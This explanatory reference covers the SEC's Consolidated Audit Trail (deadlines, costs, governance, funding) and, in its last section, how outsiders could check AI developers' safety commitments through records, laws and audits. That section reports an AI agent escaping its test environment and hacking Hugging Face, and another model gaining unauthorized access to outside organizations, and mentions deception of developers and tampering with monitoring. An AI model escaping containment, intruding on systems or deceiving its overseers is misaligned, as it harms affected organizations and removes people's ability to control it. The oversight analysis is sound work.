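In May 2020 the SEC gave the SROs a financial reason to finish the CAT. The plan let them recover part of its cost from brokers, but under the amendments described by SEC (2020), they would lose some or all of that money if they missed any of four milestones. They could collect fees for each period only after completing its milestone. The amendments covered costs from June 22, 2020, so they did not penalize the delays under Thesys.

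For the last three milestones, the SROs would lose 25% of the fees they were permitted to charge brokers as soon as they missed the date, and another 25% for every further 90 days. If they could otherwise charge $40 million for a period but finished 100 days late, they could charge only $20 million and would have to pay the other $20 million themselves. The first milestone had a harsher schedule, with steps of 45 days.

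The SEC also required a public timetable and quarterly progress reports. Each one had to go to a senior officer at every SRO and then be approved by at least two-thirds of the SROs' committee. An SRO that did not vote for a report had to explain why in public. Before this, brokers had little information beyond the SROs' own announcements, such as the assurances of 2017.

Some commenters feared that fixed dates would produce a worse system. The Financial Information Forum predicted lower-quality specifications and less discussion with brokers. The SROs warned that they might have to refuse brokers' reasonable requests for more time, and they wanted to qualify for payment once they had built and tested a function and made it available, because they could not fully control how well brokers used it.

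The SROs had a point, since the last three milestones depended on brokers keeping their error rate at 5% or less. The SEC kept this requirement for shares and simple options but dropped it from the third milestone for manual and complex options orders. The SROs expected to finish the functions for those orders on December 13, 2021, only 18 days before the milestone's deadline.

### Were the later dates met?

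The CAT NMS Plan (2024) progress report from July 2024 gives the SROs' completion dates.

| Milestone | Target | Completion according to the SROs |
|---|---|---|
| Larger brokers report share and options orders | July 31, 2020 | July 20, 2020 |
| Regulators can search linked share orders, with errors at 5% or less | December 31, 2020 | December 31, 2020 |
| OATS reporting has ended, and the CAT covers complex and manual options orders | December 31, 2021 | December 31, 2021 |
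| The whole system works, including customer data | December 30, 2022 | July 15, 2024 |

The SROs met three of the four target dates, two of them on the last possible day. That was a big improvement on 2017 and 2018. It doesn't prove that the penalties worked, because FINRA CAT had replaced Thesys a year earlier and the targets closely followed the SROs' own timetable, which the SEC had described as reasonable and feasible. Only the fourth target, which the SROs missed by 563 days, clearly tested what would happen if the work took longer than planned.

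A milestone counts as complete from the date the SROs give in a progress report, so the SROs were the first to judge whether they had earned the fees, though they also had to discuss the milestone when they filed to collect them. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Proceedings To Determine Whether To Approve or Disapprove an Amendment* (2023), the SROs' proposed funding rules would bar them from filing for past costs until they had met any applicable milestone.

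The customer database caused the long final delay. Brokers were supposed to be using it fully by July 11, 2022. In April 2023 the SROs said this would not happen before the fourth quarter, according to CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Q2 2023 Quarterly Progress Report* (2023). In August 2023 they moved the date to May 31, 2024. From then on, brokers had to correct every rejected record and every serious inconsistency by the normal deadlines. FINRA CAT then needed a month of data to produce each broker's first report card, which extended the project to July 15.

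The March 2020 decision to keep Social Security numbers out of the CAT probably added work, because FINRA CAT and the brokers had to switch to transformed versions of them. The change also made the database safer, so any extra time it took was not simply wasted.

Under the penalty schedule, a delay of more than 270 days would bar the SROs from charging brokers anything for the fourth period. They still had a reason to finish after that, because each extra month added costs they could not charge to brokers. The first fee for future costs covered spending from July 16, 2024, the day after the SROs declared the system complete, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2024).

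### Exemptions and the meaning of "complete"

In 2017 the SEC refused to move the deadlines, so its exemptions did not cause the early delays. Later exemptions gave the SROs more time for particular functions and sometimes removed the requirement.

One SEC order gave the SROs until July 31, 2024 to comply with several requirements or develop a cheaper alternative, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Grants Additional Time to Resolve CAT Compliance Implementation Issues*. It also made the SROs' requests to suspend two earlier orders unnecessary. The SROs and the SEC were still in dispute over the system years after the SEC approved the plan. The SEC later extended the relief to January 31, 2025 to give them time to negotiate a settlement, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Grants Further Extension of Exemptive Relief for CAT NMS Plan Implementation*.

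In November 2023 a new order replaced this relief. It covered the speed of one of the search tools, the deadlines for linking orders, the reprocessing of late corrections, exchanges' reports of rejected orders, links to public quotes, port settings and some representative orders. The SROs no longer had to report quarterly on their progress on the exempted requirements.

The CAT that was declared complete in July 2024 lacked some features in the 2016 plan. Some omissions were sensible, because a feature can cost more than it is worth to regulators. But the exemptions make the completion date look better than it would have if the SROs had delivered the original design. They also offer some support for the warning that firm dates can lead to an incomplete system, although cost was another reason to cut requirements.

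### OATS goes, blue sheets stay

FINRA retired OATS on September 1, 2021, four months before the third milestone's deadline, after finding that its members were reporting effectively and the CAT's data were accurate and reliable enough. Brokers had started reporting equity data to the CAT on June 22, 2020, so they reported to both systems for just over 14 months.

That was well within the SEC's 2016 forecast of up to two and a half years of duplicate reporting. The forecast was badly wrong for blue sheets. Counted from June 2020, the two and a half years ended in December 2022, but by December 2026 brokers had spent almost six and a half years reporting trades to the CAT while still answering blue sheet requests. The SEC says it did not foresee that the CAT would take eight years to build, or that it would end up without customers' details.

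When it approved the plan, the SEC told its staff to draft a proposal within six months to remove the parts of blue sheets that the CAT would duplicate. The change would take effect only once the CAT's data were accurate and reliable enough. The SROs planned to review their own rules after the SEC changed its rules. These precautions were reasonable, but they left brokers with no date for the end of the old requests.

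OATS was easier to replace because it had never contained customers' names. FINRA could retire it once the CAT had good enough order data. Regulators needed blue sheets for names as well as trades. The SEC says that it could not practically consider retiring them until the customer database, the last part of the CAT, was finished, and that regulators and firms also needed time to get used to the new database.

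They had less than seven months before the SEC stopped requiring most individuals' names and addresses in February 2025. If the SROs had met the 2022 date, the SEC would have had more than two years to test the CAT as a replacement for blue sheets, and might then have ended blue sheet requests for recent trades in shares and listed options. Regulators would still have needed another way to get names from brokers after the SEC dropped that requirement, but they could have built a narrower system for that instead of keeping the blue sheet system.

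## Who governs the Consolidated Audit Trail and who pays for it

When the SEC approved the plan for the CAT in 2016, it expected the central system to cost about $55.8 million a year. The SROs' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, according to the SEC. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026) puts the 2026 budget at roughly $156 million. These figures exclude what brokers and exchanges spend on their own reporting, which the SEC expected in 2016 to be many times larger.

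The SROs set the budget, the SEC and FINRA account for much of the data's use, and brokers are supposed to pay two-thirds of the cost. The SEC's proposal of November 20, 2026, would change all three arrangements.

### Why the forecast was wrong

The plan assumed the CAT would take in 58 billion records on each of 252 trading days, or about 14.6 trillion a year. In 2024 it took in about 154 trillion events, more than ten times as many.

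Costs grew much less than volume. The 2016 forecast works out at $3.82 per million records. Dividing the first 2025 budget by the number of events in 2024 gives $1.61 per million. The comparison is rough, because the years differ and the two counts may not use the same definition, but it suggests that the system handles each record more cheaply than the SEC expected. Falling computing prices are probably part of the reason.

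More records raise costs in several ways:

- Storage costs build up, because each day's records stay in the database for years.
- FINRA CAT has to link a whole day's records within hours, so it needs a great deal of computing power at once. It then repeats part of the work after firms send corrections.
- Regulators' searches take more computing time when there is more data to search.

Options quotes are a large part of the CAT's data volume. Suppose a company's shares have options with 20 expiration dates and 50 strike prices, in both calls (rights to buy) and puts (rights to sell). That makes 2,000 options on one company. If the share price moves by a cent, a market maker that quotes all of them on ten exchanges may send 20,000 new quotes, and ten such market makers may send 200,000. Hardly any will lead to a trade, but the exchanges report all of them to the CAT.

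SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* instead blames flaws in funding and governance for "insular decision making and significant cost overruns". The volume figures do not refute this. The Operating Committee could not have prevented the growth in quotes, but the SROs and the SEC could have asked much sooner whether every quote needed the same expensive treatment as a customer's order.

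### What the savings took away

In 2024, the SROs proposed taking options market makers' quotes out of the full linkage process. Regulators would still have each quote but would have to assemble a market maker's sequence of quotes themselves when they needed it. Starting with these quotes probably made sense, since they don't come from customer orders.

The relief on late corrections followed in September 2025. On December 18, 2025, the SROs proposed the largest package of changes, which would save about $55 million to $73 million a year, according to the law firm Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026*. The removal of customers' personal details came in January 2026. The expected savings from these measures partly overlap and started at different times, so they cannot simply be added up to explain the $92 million difference between the two budgets. The SROs cut the budget while the market was growing,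 since FINRA's count of daily events rose by 24% in 2025.

In March 2026, the SEC approved cutting the retention period from five years to three, which would reduce the stored data by 40% if volume were steady. The SEC generally has five years from a violation to seek a civil penalty, so data on a violation could be deleted before that time runs out.

Suppose a trader spoofs the market in early 2027 and a former colleague reports it in early 2031. The SEC still has time to sue, but the CAT's records of the false orders may have been deleted a year earlier. Blue sheets would not contain those orders, and the broker may not have them either, because SEC rules require brokers to keep order records for only three years. The exchanges may still have their own records, but these would not include the CAT's customer code.

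Searches that start from a trader's history also reveal less. A search limited to three years of data could still have found Sean Wygovsky, who allegedly traded ahead of clients for about six years, but it would have shown perhaps half the trades and profits.

The SROs could have limited the loss by keeping customers' orders and all trades for five years and deleting only market makers' quotes after three. That would have saved less, though perhaps not much less if quotes take up most of the storage.

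### One vote per exchange

Each SRO has one vote on the Operating Committee, regardless of how much trading it handles or how much it pays. Large companies that own several exchanges therefore have several votes. In October 2025, FINRA calculated that four exchange groups held 21 of the 27 votes. The list of SROs in the SEC's March 2026 funding order, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment*, gives the same total.

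| Owner | Votes |
|---|---|
| Cboe | 6 |
| Nasdaq | 6 |
| New York Stock Exchange group | 5 |
| MIAX | 4 |
| Five other exchanges (24X, BOX, IEX, LTSE and MEMX) | 5 |
| FINRA | 1 |

An amendment to the plan needs a two-thirds majority, which was 18 votes. The four groups could reach that number without anyone else. The three largest had 17, one short of it but more than enough for decisions that need only a simple majority. FINRA and the five independent exchanges could not block anything by themselves.

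New exchanges have changed the total since then. The Texas Stock Exchange applied to join the plan in May 2026 (SEC, 2026), and there are now 29 SROs. A two-thirds majority requires 20 votes, so the same 21 votes would still be enough.

Rule 613 gives brokers and other outsiders seats on an Advisory Committee, but no vote on what the SROs approve. Committee members may attend meetings, receive information about the system and give their views, such as that a feature is too expensive. The SROs can exclude them by voting to hold an executive session.

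The SEC has no vote either. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) reports the SEC's view that this structure has made disputes over cost and priorities hard to resolve. That view slightly understates the SEC's own influence. The SEC wrote the rule that created the CAT, must approve changes to the plan, and can change the plan itself, as it did in 2020 when it tied the SROs' fees to deadlines. But these powers are slow and formal, and they do not give the SEC a part in ordinary decisions about budgets and contracts.

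### Deciding, using and paying

| | Influence over the CAT | Use of the data | Share of the central costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Writes the rules and approves changes to the plan, but has no vote | Heavy | None |
| Exchange groups | Together control the Operating Committee | Mostly through FINRA's surveillance | One-third of the fee on trades at their exchanges |
| FINRA | One vote; its subsidiary runs the system | Heavy | One-third of the fee on off-exchange trades |
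| Brokers | Advice only | None, apart from checking their own reports | Two-thirds of the fee on every trade |

In an invented example, the SEC wants a faster search tool that would add $9 million a year to the budget. The SROs would pay $3 million of this between them and brokers $6 million, while the SEC's investigators would get the tool without the SEC giving up anything else. If the tool is worth $4 million a year to regulators, it is a waste of money, but the SEC would still gain from it, and the brokers, who would bear most of the loss, could not vote against it.

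The same arrangement can also block a useful feature. Even if the tool were worth $20 million to the SEC and FINRA, the exchange groups might resist it because they would pay part of the cost and rarely use it.

FINRA is one of the audit trail's main users, and its subsidiary is the contractor. It has only one of the 27 votes, yet it pays the SROs' share for every off-exchange trade, and those trades make up about half of share volume. FINRA pays less than half of the SROs' total bill because listed options trade only on exchanges, but it still pays far more than one twenty-seventh.

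### The fee on each trade

The 2016 plan would have based brokers' fees on message traffic (the number of records a firm generates) and the fees of exchanges and alternative trading systems on market share. The SROs proposed, withdrew and refiled several versions of a funding model before September 2023, when the SEC approved a different one that charges for completed trades.

The rate for a period is calculated in three steps:

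1. Take the CAT's budgeted costs for the period.
2. Divide them by the number of "executed equivalent shares" expected to trade. One listed share counts as one. An options contract normally counts as 100, because it usually covers 100 shares. An unlisted share counts as 0.01, since many of these trade for pennies.
3. Divide the result by three. The buyer's executing broker, the seller's executing broker and the SRO responsible for the market each pay this rate.

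FINRA's fee for May to December 2026 is $0.000001 per executed equivalent share, according to the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026). In the example from the start of this reference, Broker B bought 3,000 shares on Exchange X, so Broker B, the seller's broker and Exchange X would each owe $0.003. Broker B also bought 2,000 shares from a wholesaler, and for that trade Broker B, the wholesaler and FINRA would each owe $0.002. A trade of 50 options contracts counts as 5,000 shares, so each party would owe $0.005.

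This rate is hard to reconcile with the budget. According to the filing, the fee should recover about two-thirds of the year's budgeted costs, which would be $104 million if the budget is $156 million. At January's volume of 388 billion listed shares, the three payments would raise only about $9 million in eight months, and options would add far too little to make up the difference. The rate would have to be close to ten times as high, so either money from another source covers most of the costs or one of the published figures is wrong.

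Charging for trades is simple, and an executing broker can easily check its bill, but the charge has little connection with what a firm costs the system. If two market makers each trade a million shares, and one posts 20,000 quotes while the other posts two million, both pay the same. Under a fee on messages, the second firm would have paid much more. Such a fee would also have discouraged firms from updating their quotes, which might have led them to offer worse prices. Under the plan's principles, fees should reflect a firm's effect on the system's costs and avoid harming the market, but these goals conflict here.

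### American Securities Association v. SEC

The ASA and Citadel Securities challenged the 2023 model in the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which struck down the SEC's approval of it on July 25, 2025.

The judges did not object to the formula or the split into thirds. They found two faults in the SEC's reasoning, according to its account of the decision:

- The SEC did not justify its choice to leave the SROs free to pass their third on to brokers through later fees. On a bill of $150 million, brokers would nominally pay $100 million and the SROs $50 million. If every SRO passed on its share, brokers would pay the full $150 million, and the split the SEC had called fair would exist only on paper.
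- The SEC did not include the CAT's actual costs in its economic analysis. By 2023 those costs were far above the 2016 estimate. A model that looks acceptable for a system costing $55.8 million may not be acceptable for one that costs several times as much.

The pass-through could also weaken cost control. The exchange groups, which hold most of the votes, have some reason to keep the budget down as long as they pay part of it. They have much less reason to do so if they can recover that part from brokers.

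The court recognized that its decision would leave the CAT with no mechanism for dividing costs between SROs and brokers, and delayed the decision to give the SEC and the industry time to respond. The judgment took effect on December 1, 2025. A few days earlier, the SROs' company had told brokers that it would stop sending monthly invoices until further notice.

### A temporary model until March 2028

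The SROs filed a replacement in September 2025, before the judgment took effect. It kept the formula and added a promise not to introduce new fees that directly pass the SROs' share on to brokers. The promise was originally worded so that each SRO "agrees" not to file such a fee. In December the SROs changed this to no SRO "will" file one, partly to avoid suggesting that all of them had voted for the proposal.

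FINRA, Cboe, Citadel Securities, SIFMA and the ASA told the SEC to finish its review of the CAT before approving a permanent funding model. FINRA and Cboe suggested a temporary arrangement. The SROs' joint company opposed this, warning that its reserve would run out and that the SROs might not lend it more money. Citadel Securities had dismissed a similar warning in 2023 as an attempt to "coerce" the SEC into a premature decision.

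On March 16, 2026, the SEC approved the replacement funding model, but the SROs may not bill brokers under it after March 31, 2028. Unless the SEC acts again, the SROs would then have to pay for the CAT themselves. Brokers were due to receive their first invoices under the new model in June 2026, about seven months after invoices under the old model stopped.

The new model also faces a court challenge. One weakness is that the promise covers only new fees that pass on CAT costs directly. An exchange could raise its ordinary trading fees by the same amount, and it would be hard to prove that CAT costs were the reason. But banning every increase that might be related to the CAT would be impractical, because exchanges have many costs and change their prices often. The SEC can also defend the model as a short-term measure, a defense it did not have for the model the court rejected.

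### The proposal of November 2026

In April 2026 the SEC asked for comments on the CAT's purpose, governance, costs and funding. *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* (Doherty, 2026) reports that by August the agency was considering direct control. The SEC issued a formal proposal on November 20.

The SEC's proposal would rescind Rule 613, which requires the SROs to run the CAT together. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, explains that a new Rule 17a-26 would require each SRO and broker-dealer to report substantially the same information to the SEC or an organization it designates. The SEC would own the system and pay for it with money Congress appropriates. The Operating Committee and the fees on trades would no longer be needed.

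The SEC would also write clock requirements into its own rules. According to Legis1, most business clocks would have to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, while clocks used only for manual orders and allocations would have to stay within one second. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and during the day, and keep the logs for at least three years. Brokers already have to meet the 50-millisecond limit for most of their clocks, so the rule would barely improve the data's precision.

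Randall reports that the restructuring would cut annual operating costs by more than $100 million. Subtracting that from the 2026 budget would leave less than $56 million, about what the SEC forecast in 2016 for a tenth as much data. A change of owner could hardly save that much if firms still report substantially the same information. The figure is more plausible if it includes the cuts made since the first 2025 budget.

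The main argument for the proposal is that the SEC would have to weigh the cost of a search tool against other uses of its money, such as hiring examiners. However, the SROs would use the audit trail without paying for it directly, and might ask for features they would not have bought themselves. The SEC would need some way to rank their requests.

Comments are due by January 25, 2027. As of early December 2026, the SEC had not said when it would adopt a final rule.

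### Paying through Congress

If Congress gave the SEC more money for the CAT, taxpayers would probably not end up paying for it. The SEC recovers its appropriation through Section 31 fees, a charge on the dollar value of securities sales, so these fees would rise. Exchanges and FINRA pay them, then collect the money from brokers, who usually charge their customers.

People who trade would therefore still bear the cost, but in different proportions. If one investor sells 10,000 shares at $5 and another sells 100 shares at $500, each sale is worth $50,000 and incurs the same Section 31 fee. Under the present CAT formula, the fee on the first sale is 100 times the fee on the second. The change would shift some of the CAT's costs from firms that trade large numbers of cheap shares to firms that trade expensive ones.

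Paying for the CAT at its 2026 cost would add about 7% to the SEC's budget, which has been about $2.1 billion a year. Supporters expect the annual budget process to impose discipline, but it would also expose the CAT to political risks that the SROs' fees do not. Congress could give the SEC less than it asked for, forbid it to collect certain data, or fail to pass a budget before the fiscal year starts. Temporary spending bills usually do not fund new activities, so the SEC might have to wait for a full-year budget before it could take over the CAT's costs.

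The last full fiscal year to begin before brokers' fees expire starts on October 1, 2027. To have the money by then, the SEC would need to adopt the rule and persuade Congress to provide it within about ten months. If it failed, it could extend the temporary model, but opponents could challenge the extension too.

### Support from firms with different aims

SIFMA, FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq, Cboe and MEMX all supported funding through appropriations in their responses to the SEC's April request, according to Legis1. They have spent years arguing over who should pay, and appropriations would spare each of them a direct bill, so their agreement is weak evidence that the SEC would run the system better.

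SIFMA, Nasdaq and Cboe also want different things from the new arrangement. SIFMA has backed the November proposal, according to a report of the SIFMA (2026) statement. It wants to abolish the joint plan and has suggested that FINRA CAT could continue to operate the system, which would avoid another change of contractor like the one in 2019. Nasdaq and Cboe want all SROs to have equal access to the data. Exchanges hire FINRA for surveillance, and they can only take that work back, or credibly threaten to, if they can search the data as well as FINRA can.

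FINRA wants a guarantee that the SROs will keep their access to the data. The SROs now have a right to it under a plan they run, but under the new arrangement the SEC could narrow their access to save money or reduce the security risk. A guarantee in the final rule would protect the SROs better than a promise in the accompanying explanation, because the SEC would have to propose a rule change before it could withdraw the guarantee.

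The ASA also welcomed the proposal, although it would give the government full control of a database the group has long opposed. Its president, Chris Iacovella, called the existing system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The ASA may expect to have more influence over the SEC and Congress than it had over the Operating Committee. In filings that mentioned the CAT, it reported spending $160,000 on lobbying in the second and third quarters of 2026.

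The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a think tank that favors limited government, doubts that the CAT should exist. In its comments on the April request, CEI suggested that the SEC should ask how the system exceeds its legal powers and threatens Americans' rights. If Congress appropriated money for the CAT by name, that would partly answer the question about powers, because Congress would have knowingly funded it. The objection to collecting everyone's trades without suspicion of wrongdoing would remain, and members of Congress who share it would be able to vote on the funding every year.

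## Records that would show whether an AI developer kept its safety commitments

Brokers follow rules that the SEC and the SROs wrote, but AI developers mostly wrote their own, in documents called safety frameworks. These describe the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and the safeguards it will apply. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (GovAI). Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then built on these frameworks. Checking whether a developer kept its commitments requires records, most of which the developer holds.

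### Which commitments an outsider could check

Current frameworks contain promises of very different kinds:

- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months.
- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until OpenAI has sufficiently minimized the risks. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards while it is still developing the model.
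- Anthropic promises to keep its protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. They include classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers.

Anyone can check from the dates whether Anthropic published its reports on time. OpenAI's promise is harder to check because it depends on what counts as "sufficiently". A reviewer could confirm that OpenAI ran its tests, that its internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and that deployment came afterwards. To confirm that the remaining risk was acceptable, the reviewer would have to judge that risk again. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "compliance review" for a check on whether a company follows its framework. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework and its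 implementation are good enough.

Checking a promise to keep classifiers "at least as robust" requires a baseline. A reviewer could run the same attacks against the old and new classifiers and compare the results. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap describes a similar test, in which the company's automated attack system matched or beat the best human attacker in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three classifier generations. Anthropic was comparing attackers, but the same records could show whether the classifiers had become stronger.

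Other statements commit a company to very little. Homewood and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic policy that said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. Anthropic would comply whether or not it asked anyone. They suggest stating when consultation is required and breaking broad aims into controls that a reviewer can mark as met or unmet. For example, a company that promises to keep a safety analysis accurate after release could name two people to monitor it and review the threats every quarter.

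### The records and who has them

| Commitment | Records that would show compliance | Main holder | Second copy outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model before release | Dated results, the exact version tested, the approval to release | Developer | Partial: outside evaluators have the results of their own tests |
| Apply safeguards above a capability threshold | The decision on whether the model crossed the threshold; logs of which safeguards ran on each product | Developer | Partial: customers may keep their requests and the model's answers |
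| Protect the model's weights | Lists of people with access, access logs, results of security tests | Developer | Partial: a cloud provider that stores the weights may have its own logs |
| Limit internal use | Approvals for internal deployment; logs of what staff and AI agents did | Developer | Very little: a cloud provider knows how much computing the developer used |
| Report incidents | System logs, messages showing when staff found the problem, the report itself | Developer | Partial: the authority has the report, and an outside victim may have logs |

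Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Homewood and colleagues rate organization charts and descriptions of procedures as low in confidentiality, and evaluation results, system logs and monitoring tools as high. A developer can therefore hand over many documents at little risk to itself while withholding most of the evidence in the table.

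Even complete records may not show whether a developer kept its commitments. Suppose a developer tests version 41 of a model on March 3, trains it a little further on March 8, approves it on March 10 and releases it as version 44 on March 12. The test results, approval and release notice can all be accurate even though nobody tested the version that the public received. A reviewer would notice only if every record identified the version.

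*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that relies less on the developer's labels. Auditors would build a statistical signature of the model they examined and compare it with that of the model the developer sells.

California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. Suppose an engineer mentions a strange network connection in a message on June 1, and the security team concludes on June 20 that an agent caused it. The report is due June 16 if the engineer's message counts as discovery and July 5 if the team's conclusion does. An official who has only the report would not know about the engineer's message, and so could not tell that the earlier deadline might apply.

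### What authorities can see in December 2026

| Law | Status | What authorities can get | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 | Documents and information on request; access to test the model | Not required every year, but the Commission can evaluate models |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Incident reports; summaries of risk assessments of internal use | Not required |
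| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted; due to take effect January 1, 2027 | Incident reports | Not required |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed July 6, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Incident reports | Required every year from January 1, 2028 |

The European Commission has the broadest access. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model, including through its source code. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of yearly sales.

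A separate, voluntary EU code of practice lets developers show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess severe risks, use independent evaluators in many cases and report serious incidents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the code and California's law.

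SB 53 makes a large developer's own framework enforceable. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are due within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

But California does not routinely receive the records needed to check the framework. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. As with a blue sheet request, someone needs a reason to look. SB 53 makes tips more likely by forbidding retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks, but employees can report only what they have seen.

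Defenders of the law regard it as a first step. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy while companies design their own precautions. They also want California to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents.

New York's law is very similar in scope and substance, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Penalties there are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The first required audits are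 more than a year away.

### Access by agreement

Developers also voluntarily let some outsiders test their models under agreements, including government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Brundage and colleagues note that the terms of these agreements are rarely public, and that developers can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. An evaluator that finds no dangerous capability may have had too little time or access to find one.

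Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside check. In one, a third party reviews about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. This review does not cover substantive outcomes, so it could confirm that Anthropic published a risk report on time without assessing whether the report was correct.

The other check is an external review of a risk report's reasoning. The reviewer receives a nearly complete version and publishes its comments, which may include criticism of Anthropic. But the policy requires this review only when the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. Anthropic decides whether the first condition is met, and its executives, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the second is. The trust, a body that helps oversee the company,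 can also ask for a review at other times. Reviewers are entitled to the report but not to the logs behind it, so they may spot a weak argument more easily than a missing test.

Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. An analysis of the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the higher security standard but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

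### How outsiders learned of the escaped agents

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report, says the European Commission's AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office sent both companies requests for information on security, external evaluation and how they monitored the use of their models. By December 6 the Commission was assessing the replies, and Stanciuc reported that it could open formal investigations that month.

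Three sets of records can reveal such an incident. The developer's test logs may show the agent's commands and network connections, a cloud provider may have records of the traffic, and the organization the agent entered may have records of the intrusion. If that organization notices, it can complain without waiting for the developer, though its logs may show only an unfamiliar address, with no sign that an AI agent was responsible. If the agent stays within the developer's own network, or nobody at the target notices, outsiders depend on the developer to find and disclose the incident, so the number of known incidents is a minimum.

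Reporting laws may not cover these cases. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into another company's servers during a test and injured nobody, its developer could reasonably argue that the incident met neither definition.

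*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers in Europe disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. Some argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could struggle to obtain records of the tests developers run before a model goes on sale, which are some of the most informative.

By January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for security threats and for concerning behavior by staff or AI systems. It has also begun digitally signing all the text its models process and produce internally so that it can detect later changes, and this has already revealed one harmless fault.

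Signed logs would be very useful to an investigator after an incident, but a signature cannot show that a log is complete, because it covers only the events that were recorded. Anthropic plans to publish noteworthy findings from its central records, with review by an outside expert, but its policy does not promise to give outsiders the logs themselves.

### Compliance reviews and audits

Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of a compliance review. The smallest has an accounting firm read documents such as organization charts and board minutes, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the middle version, an accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm also study internal procedures and interview staff every year. The fullest version adds logs, direct observation and technical tests, and delays some company actions until the company complies in key areas.

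Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, with very uncertain cost estimates.

| Level | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several versions of the model through an ordinary connection; selected documents; the company's written statements | Intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
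| 2 | Samples of training and test logs; records of computing use and decisions; interviews across the company | Undisclosed training runs; problems outside the samples | $1 million or more |
| 3 | The internals of every model; detailed logs; any decision; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Tamper-evident logs across all systems; hardware checks; inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

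They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Level 2 fits most of the commitments discussed here. Auditors at that level would repeat a sample of the company's tests and check whether staff followed the release procedure. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make them possible in 2027.

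Developers have good reasons to worry about security, since a reviewer who can inspect the protection of model weights learns where it is weak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest vetting reviewers, tracking which files they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in supervised rooms. Technical methods could also help. OpenMined, a privacy technology group, has worked with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute to test a method that protects both the model and the evaluator's questions, but they have tested it only on small systems outside normal production.

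The largest developers should be able to afford audit fees, but reviews also take up the time of engineers, managers and lawyers. Both would burden smaller companies more. A level 2 audit could cost about as much as the maximum first fine in Illinois, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to pay for a thorough audit.

Reviews can also make the records less complete. Employees who fear retaliation, or worry that a written warning will later appear in a lawsuit, may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace. Homewood and colleagues recommend confidential interviews and protection for whistleblowers. These measures would help employees speak openly to reviewers, but would do less to encourage them to put their concerns in writing.

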